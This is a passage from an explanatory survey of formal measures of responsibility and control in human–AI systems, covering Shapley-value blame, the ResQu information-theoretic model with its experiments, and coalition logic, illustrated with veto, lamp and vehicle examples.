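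Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define blameworthiness for groups first. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, and they account for how difficult coordinating would have been. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating may be so difficult that the group bears little blame. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, the group bears a lot. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

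In the example that illustrates the method, a committee of seven needs four "yes" votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass, but five members vote "no". The first member believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting "yes", and that each person who joined in applying social pressure would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points, at a cost of 100 per person. She believed that changing her own vote would cost her a further 2,000. The other rows show how the figures change with a member's beliefs, costs or vote.

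| Member | Difference from the first member | Whole committee's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | each person's pressure adds only three points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | others had only a 40% chance of voting "yes" | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | voted "yes" | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The sixth member bears some blame despite voting for the bill, because she could have pressured the others. The third member thinks pressure is less effective than the first member does, so the committee's total blame falls. Her own blame rises slightly, because what one member could do alone matters more when the group has few effective ways to act.

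The members' shares add up to a single total only if everyone is judged by the same beliefs and costs. Here the total is 0.390 on the first member's beliefs and 0.560 on the fifth's. The cost term is also a reason not to interpret the result as control, because a reviewer who would lose her job for vetoing a release may deserve little blame for staying silent even though she could have stopped it.

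### Two vehicles on snow

Mu and Najib divide a probability and leave out costs and beliefs. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach an uncontrolled junction in snow. Each can brake or not, and they crash unless at least one stops. The first vehicle fails to stop with probability 0.2 even if it brakes, and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash.

To find the value of a coalition, Mu and Najib keep its members' actual strategies and assume that everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely:

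v(A) = the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside A could have achieved, given what A's members did

If both vehicles are in the coalition, neither is left to prevent the crash, so the probability of a crash is 1. If only the first vehicle is in the coalition, the second brakes but fails to stop with probability 0.6. If only the second is in it, the first brakes but fails to stop with probability 0.2. If the coalition is empty, both brake, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

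The total to divide, which Mu and Najib call the *attributable value*, is v(everyone) − v(nobody) = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained even if both vehicles had done their best, so neither is responsible for it. With two agents there are only two orders of joining, so the shares are

First vehicle: 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second vehicle: 1/2 × (0.2 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

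The first vehicle therefore bears about 73% of the attributable value, although both vehicles did the same thing. It bears more because its braking would have reduced the risk of a crash more. By braking alone, the first vehicle could have cut the risk from 1 to 0.2, while the second could only have cut it to 0.6. If both had braked and crashed anyway, the attributable value would have been 0 and neither would have borne any responsibility.

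The same shares can be derived without assuming that outsiders do their best to prevent the crash, an assumption that may seem unrealistic. A coalition's value can instead be defined as the amount by which it could have reduced the risk while everyone else behaved as they actually did. The values are then 0.8 for the first vehicle, 0.4 for the second and 0.88 for both, and the Shapley value again gives 0.64 and 0.24. The shares thus measure how much prevention each vehicle failed to provide.

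An agent's share therefore depends on what the others could have done. If the second vehicle had perfect brakes, the same method would give it 0.6, and the first vehicle's share would fall from 0.64 to 0.4 without any change in its own behaviour or abilities. Similarly, an AI system's share of responsibility for an accident could fall because its human supervisor had received a better emergency stop button, even if she never pressed it.

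Shares also depend on how one describes the outcome, so whoever chooses the description can change them considerably. Mu and Najib state that if one outcome implies a broader, avoidable one, no agent's share is smaller for the broader outcome. The lamp is a counterexample. Suppose both switches are at 0, so the lamp is off. For the outcome "the human's switch is at 0 and the lamp is off", the human and the AI each get 1/2. For the broader outcome "the human's switch is at 0", the human gets 1 and the AI gets 0. Mu and Najib's proof assumes that raising every coalition's value can't lower anyone's share, but shares depend on the differences between the values. The AI's loss is reasonable, since it had no influence over the human's switch.

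### Three kinds of responsibility

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) derives shares from three questions about what a coalition could have done.

- *Forward* responsibility: could it have guaranteed from the start that the outcome would not happen?
- *Strategic backward* responsibility: was there a point in the actual course of events when it could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew?
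- *Causal backward* responsibility: could it have avoided the outcome, given the strategies that the others actually followed?

A coalition counts as responsible only if no smaller part of it would suffice. The value v(C) is 1 if C contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then divides responsibility among the agents.

The lamp example appears in their paper as matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the outcome is a mismatch. If neither sees the other's choice, all three definitions give each player a share of 1/2, but for different reasons. Each player could have prevented the mismatch by choosing differently, so each is causally responsible alone. Neither could have guaranteed a match without knowing the other's choice, so only the pair is responsible in the forward and strategic senses. If the AI at the lamp sees the human's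 switch before setting its own, it can always keep the lamp off, and its forward share rises to 1.

The definitions diverge in the veto example. Suppose the AI proposes a release, and three reviewers see the proposal but not one another's decisions.

| What happened | Forward | Strategic | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody vetoed, released | 1/4 for each party | 1/4 for each party | 1/4 for each party |
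| One vetoed, stopped | 1/4 for each party | 1/3 for each reviewer | 1 for the vetoing reviewer |
| All three vetoed, stopped | 1/4 for each party | 1/3 for each reviewer | 1/3 for each reviewer |

When only one reviewer vetoes, the strategic shares give each of the other two reviewers a third of the responsibility for stopping the release, though neither helped cause it, because only all three together could have guaranteed that the release went ahead. The causal shares are a more plausible measure of who controlled this outcome.

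The forward shares have a different weakness. Each party's share is 1/4 for both a release and a stop, even though any one party can prevent a release and it takes all four to prevent a stop. Coleman's power to prevent and power to initiate do reflect this difference.

The causal shares do capture the difference that Chockler and Halpern saw between a 1–0 election and a 100–99 one, since each winning voter gets 1 in the first and 1/100 in the second. If a candidate loses 7–4, two of the seven winning voters would have had to switch to change the result, so each gets 1/7. (Baier and colleagues put this share at 1/4, which seems to be a slip, since seven equal shares must add up to 1.)

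Causal shares can also reflect how people would have reacted to one another. In one example, saving three car accident victims takes three helpers, and four bystanders arrive in turn. Only the first helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third bystander's decision to help would therefore have been enough to save everyone, so the third gets a share of 2/3. The second and fourth get 1/6 each, because they could have saved everyone only if both had helped.

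Unlike Halpern and Pearl, Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle, even though Suzy's rock hit it first. They object to Halpern's modified definition on the grounds that a rock's missing is not a choice any agent made. They argue that if two assassins shot someone at the same moment, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first.

They also say that their values are not meant to be compared across types of responsibility, courses of events or models. A value shows only how one player stands relative to the others in the same game. A report that the human share of control rose from 50% last year to 75% this year would make such a comparison if the process had changed in between.

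### Adding people without adding control

The veto example shows that such a comparison depends on how many parties are counted. With n reviewers, the humans' combined share of an unvetoed release is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 with one reviewer, 3/4 with three and 10/11 with ten. Suppose a company has one careful reviewer and hires nine more who approve everything. The same releases go out as before, but the humans' share rises from 50% to about 91%. The company could also lower the humans' share by splitting its AI system into ten agents that must all agree before a release. A single human reviewer's share would then be 1/11.

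Heitzig and Hiller adopt two axioms that rule this out. *Independence of group composition* requires that a group's responsibility stay the same if one agent takes over the decisions of two members. *Independence of others' agency* requires that it stay the same if a mechanism with uncertain results, such as the weather, takes over the decisions of someone outside the group. The Shapley value violates both. If one person makes all three reviewers' decisions, the human total falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If automatic checks replace two of the three reviewers and aren't counted as agents, the remaining reviewer's share rises from 1/4 to 1/2, even though she can do exactly what she could before.

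Heitzig and Hiller measure responsibility in units of probability. One of their measures is the largest difference that a group's choices could make to the probability of the outcome, across all the ways the others might act. For a release, this is 1 for the AI, 1 for each reviewer and 1 for all the reviewers together, however many there are. Adding reviewers therefore can't raise the reviewers' combined figure, but the figures are no longer shares. Some of the measures can assign a group less responsibility than one of its members has, and some can exceed 1 when people vote in two rounds. None of the measures they tested satisfies all their axioms.

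Another remedy keeps the Shapley value but divides the fraction of bad releases that the reviewers stop. A coalition's value is then the fraction its members would stop if everyone else approved everything. If three reviewers each independently miss 20% of bad releases, together they stop 99.2%, and each gets a share of 0.331. If they all rely on the same AI-written summary and miss the same releases, they stop only 80%, and each gets 0.267. A fourth reviewer who approves everything adds nothing to any coalition, so she gets 0 and the total doesn't change. These shares apply to the reviewers' policies, whereas the earlier ones applied to a single decision. However, they only compare reviewers with one another. The AI gets no share because its proposals are treated as given.

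### Naming the responsible party

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) do not divide responsibility into percentages. They object that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes more to a task. They also want to judge an AI system by what a responsible system ought to have known, not just by the effects of its actions.

Their method compares a joint human–AI process with one in which a human decides everything. The overall blameworthiness of introducing the AI is how much it raises the probability of a wrong decision, discounted if the AI makes the process cheaper. An individual error is *inevitable* if a human working alone would also have made it, and *avoidable* otherwise. They also record whether the AI flagged the case for human review.

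In their first case study, the researchers looked at the grading of essays written by American eighth-grade students. Two people had originally scored each essay, and the researchers replaced one of them with GPT-4. They measured agreement with the original final scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.478, so they put the blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This number is hard to interpret because it isn't an increase in the probability of error, as their definition requires, and because the reference scores came from people, which makes the human-only process correct almost by definition. It also doesn't separate GPT-4's contribution from that of the remaining human grader.

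The second study is closer to the definitions. A simple neural network examined chest X-rays for pneumonia and passed uncertain cases to a simulated doctor, a stronger neural network called ResNet-18. The system's F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the simulated doctor alone. Qi and colleagues classified the errors as follows.

| Would the doctor alone have made the error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Errors | Who is responsible |
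|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism |
| No | No | 73 | The AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism |

The AI and the designers are thus responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, but in 83 of those cases, more than half, flagging the image would have made no difference. Qi and colleagues accept this because they think an AI system should always consider whether human review might help. That is a reasonable standard of conduct, but it goes too far as a measure of control because it counts errors that flagging would not have prevented. The method also provides no way to divide responsibility between the AI and its designers. And because no real doctor took part, the study couldn't measure how often a person would have deferred to the AI's opinion on a flagged case.

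### Whether interacting causes have shares

Some critics think the search for a better rule is misguided, because there is often nothing to divide. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic argument in 1974, in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, against attempts to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. He concluded that two causes have no separate contributions when the effect of one depends on the other. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count each person's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall is due to each.

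The example of the vehicles on snow shows how much of a total this objection can affect. If the second vehicle had braked, the first vehicle's failure to brake would have added 0.48 to the risk of a crash. If the first had braked, the second's failure would have added 0.08. These add up to 0.56, but the two failures together added 0.88. The remaining 0.32 arose only because both vehicles failed to brake. The Shapley value splits it in half, so each vehicle's share is its separate contribution plus 0.16.

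In the running examples, the whole outcome comes from the interaction between choices, so each share is an equal split of it. No party's choice guarantees any part of an unvetoed release without the others, and neither switch alone determines anything about the lamp. But in the lottery with three tickets for the human and seven for the AI, each party's choice has the same effect whatever the other does, so the human's 30% share doesn't depend on a convention for dividing the outcome.

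Defenders of the Shapley value can accept all of this, because a fair division needn't correspond to a physical fact. The two builders can divide their pay fairly without knowing which part of the wall is due to the mortar. The Shapley value was designed for such problems, and people also use it to divide the costs of shared resources. Its axioms are requirements of fairness, which people can debate and adopt before they know whom the result will favour. Mu and Najib say they don't claim to offer a definitive account of responsibility.

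This reply is good for dividing compensation between the operator of an AI system and the employer of its human supervisor. It is weaker for judging how much control the human had, because people who ask about control usually want to know what she could have changed. A sole reviewer who lets a release through and the human at the lamp each get a share of 1/2, although only the reviewer could have guaranteed a particular outcome by herself.

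## Measuring the human share in automated systems with information theory

An engineer who designs a control room or a review process has to decide what the human will do before there is any outcome to assign responsibility for. For this purpose, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of the human's average share of responsibility over all the situations the system is likely to meet. It measures how uncertain the system's output remains to someone who already knows everything the automation did and, unlike the Shapley value, does not involve coalitions.

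Douer and Meyer rejected Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1) for system design because it assigns responsibility for a known outcome of known actions in a deterministic model, while a designer needs an average over uncertain future events. They add that most humans and machines are neither full substitutes nor full complements, since each does an interdependent part of the same job. The first objection is only partly fair, because Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is already an average that a designer can calculate in advance. But degrees of blame aren't shares, and Douer and Meyer wanted to divide responsibility between a human and a machine.

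### Four stages and one formula

The ResQu model divides the work into four stages, taken from earlier research on automation:

- Information acquisition: the human and the automation each take measurements of the environment.
- Information analysis: each estimates how likely the possible states of the environment are.
- Action selection: each picks a preferred action.
- Action implementation: the system carries out one action, Z, which depends on both choices and on how the design combines them.

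Either side can pass its results to the other along the way. An alarm, for example, analyses its own measurements and leaves the operator to decide what to do. The human's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The denominator is the entropy of the implemented action, and the numerator is the entropy that remains, on average, given all the automation's variables. Under the model's assumption that the system has no internal noise, any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The human's share is 0 if the automation's variables fully determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

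Suppose an aid recommends approval half the time and rejection half the time. A human makes the final decision and overrides the aid at random in 10% of cases. Approval and rejection are still equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the decision agrees with it with probability 0.9, so

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and her share is about 0.47. Overriding one recommendation in ten is therefore enough for nearly half the responsibility. The relation between overrides and shares is far from proportional:

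| Recommendations overridden at random | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| All | 0 |

Someone who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends scores 0, because the aid's output perfectly predicts her decisions.

In the veto example with one reviewer, where the AI proposes half the time and she independently vetoes half the time, the release has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Given the AI's choice, 0.5 bits remain, so her share is 0.5/0.811, or about 0.62. The same calculation for the AI, given her choice, also yields 0.62. In the lamp example, with both switches set by fair coin flips, each party's share is 1. Douer and Meyer calculate only the human's share and attribute the rest to the automation, which hides this overlap. Of the 0.811 bits in the veto example, the AI's proposal and the reviewer's veto each account for 0.311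 on their own. The remaining 0.189 bits come from their interaction, and the formula assigns them all to the reviewer.

### A weapon system with a human in charge

Douer and Meyer's main application is a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or as "noise", something that resembles a target but that the weapon shouldn't attack. A human operator always makes the final decision, and can stop an attack that the automation recommends or order one that it recommends against. The outcome is therefore the operator's choice X, and the formula reduces to H(X | Y)/H(X), where Y is the automation's classification.

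Douer and Meyer calculate the share using signal detection theory, a standard mathematical treatment of telling signals from noise. The human and the automation each observe a different property of the object. For each observer, the values follow one bell curve for targets and another of the same width for noise. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the observer's *sensitivity*. They vary it from 0.6, where an unbiased observer is right about 62% of the time, to 3, where an unbiased observer is right about 93% of the time.

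Each observer classifies an object as a target if the evidence passes a threshold, which depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In the main example, one object in five is a target. The operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the automation is, so she requires less evidence to call an object a target when the automation classifies it as one, and more when the automation classifies it as noise.

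The human's share of responsibility rises with her own sensitivity and falls with the automation's. Her share is below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 above three times. If she is more than three times as sensitive as the automation, she has almost all of the responsibility. When they are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, since poor automation gives her little reason to change her mind.

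The operator can overrule the automation every time, so her empowerment over each attack is still 1 bit. Her share is low because a rational person who knows that the automation is much better than she is will seldom overrule it.

These results assume that the operator and the designers have the same preferences. Suppose the designers mainly want to avoid missing targets, while the operator mainly wants to avoid killing civilians. She then can't simply accept the system's report of a target. When the automation is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% if their thresholds are similar, but 40–50% if the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. So a designer could increase the human's share without improving human control, by giving her an aid with the wrong priorities.

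Douer and Meyer also compare two common designs. An attack goes ahead only if the operator authorises it when she is *in the loop*, and unless she stops it when she is *on the loop*. The two designs can give her exactly the same share, because the same information passes between the same parties. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this finding depends on leaving time out of the model. If the operator is distracted or has only two seconds to respond, the first system does not attack and the second does.

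They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because they may prompt organisations to add people who satisfy a regulation without affecting the results. They think that as automation improves, designers will have to choose between removing the human and deliberately limiting the automation. This seems too strong, because an average share does not measure the stakes. A reviewer who overrides one recommendation in a thousand has a share of about 0.01, even if each override prevents a disaster.

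### Theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility

Real operators aren't perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They compared the *theoretical* share of an ideal human with the *measured* share, calculated from participants' decisions, and with *subjective* responsibility, assessed with a questionnaire.

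In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. Each product appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective products, which made up 40% of the total, were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed the aid's classification. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and two for accepting a defective one. The overlap was large for half of the participants (a sensitivity of 1) and smaller for the other half (2.3).

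Every participant worked with two aids, which had the same two levels of sensitivity and classified 69% and 87% of products correctly. They judged 100 products with each aid, and the first 50 were mainly for learning.

The second experiment had 30 participants, all with the lower sensitivity, and two aids with the higher sensitivity. One aid weighted the two kinds of mistake the same way as the participants' points. The other weighted them very differently, catching 99.6% of defective products but also flagging 65% of good ones.

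| Participants | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

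Across these six conditions, the theoretical and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. A correlation can be this high even if the predictions are consistently too extreme, and here the measured share rose by only about six percentage points for every ten that the model predicted.

The largest errors came from less accurate participants who had an accurate aid with the same priorities as theirs. On the experiment's figures, an ideal participant in this position would overrule the aid in only about 1.6% of trials, which gives the theoretical share of 12%. Overruling it at random in one trial in ten would give a share of roughly 46%. These participants had a larger share of the responsibility than the model recommended, and it made the results worse. In the first experiment, they and the aid together achieved a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone achieved 2.3, so they would have done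 better to copy the aid every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability, which earlier studies had also found, especially among poor performers.

Participants' ratings of their own contribution correlated with the measured shares at 0.943. However, the ratings depended more on how good participants thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. If a supervisor asks operators whether they are still in control, their answers may therefore mostly reflect their opinion of the machine.

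The participants were mainly engineering undergraduates, who did a simple task and got immediate feedback. Their aids were lights whose fixed error rates they could learn in 50 trials. A language model that explains its recommendations, and is more reliable on some subjects than on others, would be much harder to judge. The experiments therefore can't establish how well the information-theoretic model predicts people's reliance on such a system.

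### The operator who always agrees

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, one of the thirty sensors short-circuits and indicates that a full container is empty. Cleaning a full container ruins the milk. An operator who doubts an alert can go and look inside the container, which takes about 15 minutes.

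An alert that a container is empty is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty 90% of the time. Even if an operator thinks the container is full, then, the probability that it is empty after an alert is 99.775%. An unnecessary check costs the factory 750 shekels, and cleaning a full container costs 5,040. The expected cost of checking is therefore 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels, while the expected cost of cleaning without checking is 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11. Because the best policy is always to comply with the alert, an operator who follows that policy has a share of 0.

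The researchers then asked five employees about a case in which an operator had complied with a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. Douer and colleagues see this as a bias that could lead companies to blame operators unfairly.

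Five people are too few to establish a bias, and the four who blamed the operator may have been answering a different question. If he had checked the container, he would have saved the milk, so his choice was pivotal and his degree of responsibility was 1. The share of 0 describes his policy of always complying. That share is a good reason not to punish him, but it doesn't mean he had no control over the loss.

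Two reviewers who agree with every recommendation also both get a share of 0, even if one approves everything without looking and the other checks carefully and would reject a bad recommendation, but the aid hasn't made a mistake yet. Douer and colleagues consider a share of 0 logical for an operator who always complies, because such a person only converts the system's indications into actions. That describes the first reviewer but not the second. An organisation could tell them apart by planting some faulty recommendations, since only the second reviewer's share would then rise above 0.

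### The human who flips a coin

A human who ignores the aid and decides every case by flipping a coin gets a share of 1, the highest possible. This is correct in one respect, since the aid had no influence on the decisions. But it would be odd to say she was in full control when she left every decision to the coin.

Less extreme cases have the same problem, because the formula has no variable for the right answer. Suppose an aid recommends approval and rejection equally often, and 10% of each kind of recommendation is wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly the wrong ones, and another overrides 10% at random. Both have a share of 0.47. The first reviewer raises the proportion of correct decisions from 90% to 100%, while the second lowers it to 82%. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin avoid this problem by defining blameworthiness in terms of wrong decisions, although their measure isn't a share.

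The formula can even give a share to someone who does nothing. If she always complies but a faulty connection reverses one command in ten, the calculation again gives 0.47. Douer and Meyer exclude this case by assuming no noise inside the system. The theoretical version of the measure also excludes the coin flipper in most cases, because an ideal human wouldn't ignore useful information. The measured version doesn't assume an ideal human, so an auditor should report the human's share together with her accuracy.

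### Responsibility for a single past event

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its monitoring systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases. If someone has used a system many times, an investigator can calculate her average share of responsibility from the records. This calculation needs probabilities, which a single event can't provide, so Douer and Meyer add two measures for single events in which the human made the final decision.

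The first is the human's share in forming the information behind the decision. Let p be the probabilities that a rational person would assign to the possible states of the environment, given all the information available. Let p_S be the probabilities based only on the system's information, and p_H those based only on what the human observed for herself. Her share is

D(p, p_S) / [D(p, p_S) + D(p, p_H)]

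where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The closer the combined estimate is to the system's own, the smaller the human's share.

The second measure, *reasonability*, compares the expected utility U of the action she chose with that of the best available action:

Reasonability = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

This is 1 for the best action and close to 0 for a much worse one.

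In their worked example, one case in five is a genuine signal, and the system reports a signal. The probability that it is real is 72% on the system's information alone, 1% on the human's own observation alone, and 8% on both together. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the system's and 0.16 from hers, so her share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. She rejects the report, and the signal turns out to be real. With the example's payoffs, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for accepting, so her decision has a reasonability of 1 even though it led to the worst result.

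These measures partly answer the earlier objections. Suppose the aid and a careful reviewer each have independent evidence that raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 80%. Together, their evidence raises it to about 94%. This combined estimate is equally far from their separate estimates, so the reviewer's share is 0.5. A reviewer who never looked has no information of her own, so her share is 0. A coin flipper who happens to pick a much worse action gets a reasonability close to 0, but one who happens to pick the right action still gets 1.

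The information share assumes that the human combined the evidence rationally, so a reviewer who saw the evidence but ignored it gets the same share as one who used it. An investigator also has to reconstruct what the reviewer observed. Reasonability depends on the units of the payoffs. In the worked example, accepting the report has a reasonability of almost 0, but dividing every payoff by ten raises it to about 0.2. The decision is the same in both cases, so the number means little unless everyone agrees on the scale beforehand.

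### Information that both parties have

Suppose an AI proposes a release exactly when a test report is good, and a reviewer who reads the same report vetoes exactly when it is bad. The AI's proposal predicts every release, so the reviewer's average share is 0, although she would make the same decisions without the AI. The AI's share would also be 0 if it were calculated by taking her decisions as given. Both use the information in the report, but the ResQu formula assigns all of it to the automation.

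Douer and Meyer intend this, since they define the share as the human's *unique* contribution. This definition suits a designer who wants to know what a human adds to an existing system. They avoid the problem in their weapon model by assuming that the human and the automation observe uncorrelated properties. In practice, people often see much the same data as the machine, so a low share may reflect that overlap rather than deference to the machine.

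Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, make the opposite choice for text that people write with language models. If x is the human's input and y is the finished text, the human contribution is

φ = I(x; y) / I(y) = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Here I(y) is −log p(y), which measures how surprising the text would be if the model produced it without input, and I(y | x) measures how surprising it is given the input. If a text has 200 bits of surprise without the input and 50 bits with it, the human contribution is 150/200, or 75%. Anything in the text that the input makes predictable counts as the human's contribution, even if the model would probably have written it anyway.

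Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They asked language models to polish the full text, or to write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. With the models Llama-3 and Mixtral, φ fell as the human supplied less. They also asked three people which text in each of 1,500 pairs had the greater human contribution, and 95.93% of the results agreed with φ. But they included only pairs that differed by more than 0.1 in φ, which left out the hardest comparisons.

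φ can be high even when the human decided little. If a model always gave the same reply to a given prompt, knowing the prompt would remove all uncertainty about the reply. The human contribution would then be 100%, even if she had typed only a title and the model had written the whole article. Under ResQu, her share would also be 100% if she had typed the title independently of the model, but 0% if she had copied it from the model's suggestion. φ would be 100% in both cases because its formula doesn't account for where her input came from.

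### Systems that change over time

The average share also requires the system to be *stationary*, which means that its probabilities don't change over time, and *ergodic*, so that a long enough record reveals those probabilities. In practice, the probabilities can change as people learn, get tired or lose interest, and as developers update their products.

Suppose a reviewer overrides 20% of the aid's recommendations at random in the first half of a year and none in the second, while the aid recommends approval and rejection equally often throughout. Her share is 0.72 in the first half and 0 in the second, an average of 0.36. If an auditor combines the records for the whole year, she seems to override 10% throughout, and her share comes out at 0.47. More importantly, the auditor cannot tell from the combined figure that she has stopped overriding the aid.

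Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the human share repeatedly to see whether it stabilizes, or calculating it only over periods when little changed. They also recommend testing how sensitive the result is to errors in the probabilities. These precautions are reasonable for a factory sensor that behaves the same way for years. They are harder to follow when a developer updates an AI system every few weeks, because there may be too few decisions between updates to estimate how often the human would overrule the system.

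## What an agent can enforce in coalition logic, alternating-time temporal logic and STIT

An agent can *enforce* an outcome if it has a strategy that guarantees the outcome whatever the other agents do. Whether it can do so therefore doesn't depend on what the others did on a particular occasion or what they usually do. Even if an AI system changes too often for anyone to calculate a human's share of its decisions, it can still be clear what she can enforce. For example, a reviewer with a veto can stop a release on her first day, before there are any decisions to analyse.

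Coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic describe what agents could guarantee, while STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that") describes what they do guarantee through their actual choices.

### Concurrent game structures

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, use a model called a *concurrent game structure*, which also works for coalition logic. It consists of

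- a set of agents and a set of states, with a list of the facts that are true in each state;
- the moves available to each agent in each state, of which there is always at least one;
- a rule that gives the next state for every combination of moves, one from each agent.

In the veto example with three reviewers, each party has two moves, and only one of the 16 combinations leads to a state where the software is released. The rule for the next state plays the same role as the equation for R in the causal model. But the game structure has no equations or probabilities for the agents' choices, so it gives no information about which moves they will make. An agent with nothing to decide in a state has a single move there, so the same definition covers agents who act in turn.

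### Coalition logic

Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) presented coalition logic, whose characteristic statement is [C]φ, read as "coalition C can bring about φ". This is true in a state if C's members have moves there that make φ true in the next state, whatever everyone else does.

| Coalition | Can enforce a stop | Can enforce a release |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | yes | no |
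| Any one reviewer | yes | no |
| All three reviewers | yes | no |
| The AI and two reviewers | yes | no |
| The AI and all three reviewers | yes | yes |

Any reviewer can enforce a stop, but even all the humans together can't enforce a release, because the AI can withhold its proposal. In the lamp example, the human and the AI can enforce either result, but only by acting together.

An *effectivity function* E assigns to each coalition C the sets of outcomes it can enforce. A set X belongs to E(C) if C can guarantee that the outcome will be in X. The definition uses sets because a coalition can often rule out some outcomes without being able to choose among the rest.

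The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the voting rules of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so France, Germany and Italy could pass one together. France and Germany alone could not, but they could block any proposal because the other countries had only nine votes. The encyclopedia entry overlooks blocking and gives no power to any coalition with fewer than 12 votes. Luxembourg could enforce nothing and added nothing to any coalition, because all the other countries had even numbers of votes and no group of them could be exactly one vote short. A human reviewer on a badly designed panel could likewise have a vote but no power.

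Pauly called an effectivity function *playable* if it meets these conditions:

- Outcome monotonicity: a coalition that can enforce an outcome can also enforce any less specific outcome that includes it.
- Liveness: no coalition can enforce something impossible.
- Safety: every coalition can enforce that some outcome or other occurs.
- N-maximality: all the agents together can enforce any outcome that isn't already ruled out whatever they do.
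- Superadditivity: if C can enforce X, D can enforce Y, and the two coalitions have no members in common, then together they can enforce X and Y at once.

The reviewers can't enforce a release, by superadditivity. If they could, then since the AI can enforce a stop, the four of them together could enforce both a release and a stop, which liveness rules out. By the same reasoning, if a human can enforce both an outcome and its opposite, nobody else can enforce either. At most one agent can therefore have complete control over an outcome in this sense, whereas any number of agents can have a degree of responsibility of 1 for it.

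Superadditivity assumes that one agent's action never blocks another's. This fails when two operators can each take the only seat at a control desk, since they can't both take it. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops this assumption. It also drops the assumptions that every coalition always has a joint action available and that the actions of all agents together always lead to a single outcome.

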